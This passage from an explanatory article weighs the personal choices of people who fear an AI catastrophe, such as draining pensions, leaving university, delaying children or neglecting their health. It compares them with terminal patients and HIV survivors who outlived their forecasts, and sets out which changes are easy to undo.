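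This only works if he can get the money out. Mowshowitz points out that emptying an American retirement account early normally incurs a 10% penalty plus the tax due, but that after enough years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. In the example, a 10% penalty would reduce the value of waiting to about 1.48. According to *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, US means tests also generally don't count retirement accounts, and people who lose a lawsuit can keep what is in a 401(k), the usual workplace account.

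The calculation also assumes that the money cannot affect the risk. Someone who could use $10,000 to help prevent a catastrophe would have to compare that option with both saving and spending the money. The calculation also leaves out other people, such as a husband who thinks the risk is 1% and is counting on a shared pension.

### Patients who lived

Some terminally ill patients have had to live with plans they made for an early death. In a 2014 study in the *Journal of Palliative Medicine*, Joan Teno and colleagues found that about 18% of the people who left Medicare hospice programmes in 2010 left alive. Some of them had improved, and others had moved or changed hospice.

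The American humorist Art Buchwald entered a hospice in Washington in February 2006 after refusing dialysis. He planned his funeral, but his kidneys began working again and he went home in July. He wrote a book about the experience and died in January 2007. A patient who gains a few months like this can usually manage financially even if he has spent freely.

People with HIV who were still alive when the new drug combinations arrived in 1996 often gained decades. Before that, many had sold their life insurance in deals called viatical settlements. An investor paid the patient part of the policy's value, took over the premiums, and collected the full amount when the patient died. Guidelines from US state insurance regulators called for paying at least 80% of the policy's value to someone with less than six months to live, and at least 60% to someone with between 18 months and two years. In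 July 1996, as doctors reported how well the drugs worked, the viatical company Dignity Partners stopped buying policies from people with AIDS.

Newspapers at the time described people who had also left work and run up credit card bills they never expected to pay. They now had to pay rent, get health insurance and explain the years missing from their CVs. Reliable figures on how many got into debt are hard to find.

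Many of them had still made a reasonable choice. They needed the money for rent and medicine, and their doctors had based their forecasts on the deaths of thousands of similar patients. If 100 people each have a 95% chance of dying within two years and all spend their savings, about 95 will have chosen well and about five will outlive their money, though none of them reasoned badly. Sean Strub sold his life insurance to start *POZ*, a magazine for people with HIV, in 1994. He became very ill but recovered on the new drugs, and he still had the magazine.

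Of all patients, these survivors are the most like a healthy person who fears AI, because both could have half a lifetime ahead of them if the forecast is wrong. The person who fears AI has less reason to gamble on her forecast, since no record of earlier deaths supports it. A treaty or a technical discovery could also change her prospects as suddenly as the new drugs changed theirs.

### Leaving education

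Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Joshua Clymer, who took a gap year from Columbia University in his second year. He thought AI would probably replace most jobs within 20 years. In 2025 Forbes reported that Alice Blair had left MIT because she feared AI might kill her before she graduated. She took a job as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI.

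A student with an offer like Blair's has a reason to leave beyond enjoying the time left. If the catastrophe is five years away, three years of useful work now may matter more than a lifetime of work that starts too late. A student who leaves without such an offer gets only free time in exchange for the degree. In both cases a leave of absence is safer than withdrawing, because the student can go back. Someone who hates law school and is there only for the salary they expect to earn at 40 has more reason to leave than someone who enjoys the course.

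### Having children

*Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report (Shammas, September 2026), describes how Molly Kinder was walking home from her children's school when she read warnings of extinction on her phone and stopped in the street. Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian version of the story, also describes Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia. Climate change had made Black hesitate to have a child. Her late mother had faced the same choice and written in a note that life was worth repeating, which helped Black decide. Her son is now three and a half, and AI has become a constant low-level worry for her.

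One father wrote online that he and his wife had put off a second child indefinitely after his AI timeline shortened in 2020. They both badly wanted another, and could have had one by the time he wrote.

Mowshowitz says people who want children should still have them, except for a very small number who are unusually well placed to reduce the danger. He would rather exist for a short time than never exist, and thinks children give their parents something to protect. Someone who has read Ruby on his daughter may reply that having a child to protect can also be heartbreaking. A child who dies after eight happy years has had a good life, but a terribly short one, and a parent may not want to knowingly risk that. Parents have taken greater risks in the past. In 1800, roughly four in ten children worldwide died before they were five, but parents then had little control over whether to have children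 and could hope that some would grow up.

How much a couple loses by waiting to have a child depends largely on their age. At 27 they can put the decision off for two years and see what happens, but at 40 they may lose the chance altogether, so putting it off is close to deciding against. Frozen eggs improve the odds but do not guarantee a baby. The Straits Times' *Why so few babies?* describes an American couple who paused their plans in 2025 because of wildfires, politics and money, and links falling birth rates in many countries to fear of the future. People can always find a reason to wait another year, so a couple who want a child could agree on a date after which they will stop waiting for better news.

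Parents also have to decide what to tell their children. Mowshowitz would not hide the danger of AI from his, just as he would not hide the existence of nuclear weapons, but he sees no use in telling a child that she might not live to grow up.

### Health

Neglecting one's health is usually a bad choice, whatever the forecast. Exercise improves sleep and mood within weeks, so Aella was giving up benefits she could have had before any catastrophe. Hope about AI can also lead people to neglect their health. 不懂经 repeats a story that some young AI researchers in Silicon Valley have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer within a few years.

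A 2013 study by Prabhat Jha and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that smokers lost at least ten years of life, but that those who quit before 40 avoided about 90% of the extra risk of death. A few years of smoking might therefore do little lasting harm to someone who could stop as soon as the forecast changed. But nicotine makes stopping difficult, and hard drugs can kill someone the first time they use them.

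A dying patient can stop worrying about some long-term concerns. Doctors often take people near death off cholesterol-lowering drugs, because the benefit would come too late. A healthy 30-year-old who expects an AI catastrophe has no equivalent treatment to drop, except perhaps a few that are unpleasant and very slow to work.

### Changes that are easy to undo

How much a change would cost if the world carried on is often easier to judge than the chance of catastrophe.

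| Change | If the catastrophe does not come |
|---|---|
| Seeing friends and family more, or mending a quarrel | Nothing to undo |
| Taking a long-planned trip early | The money has gone, but so has the need to take the trip later |
| Saving somewhat less for two years | Some lost growth, and larger payments afterwards |
| Taking a year's leave from university | A year's delay |
| Leaving university for good | Reapplying, or a narrower choice of jobs |
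| Emptying a pension or running up large debts | Many years of repayment, or poverty in old age |
| Giving up on having children | Permanent after a certain age |
| Taking up smoking or hard drugs | Possibly addiction, illness or death |

Someone has good reason to make the changes in the first two rows whether they put the risk at 5% or 90%, because people die early of other things and a trip is often more fun at 35 than at 70. Saving a little less or taking a year's leave is sensible over a fairly wide range of estimates, as long as the money or time goes to something worthwhile. The changes in the last four rows require either great confidence in the forecast or some other good reason, such as already not wanting children.

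If one partner thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is 60% and the other thinks it is 2%, they can still book a holiday without first agreeing on a number. They could halve their pension contributions for two years to pay for it, write down now what news would make them extend the cut, and return to full contributions if none of it has happened by then.
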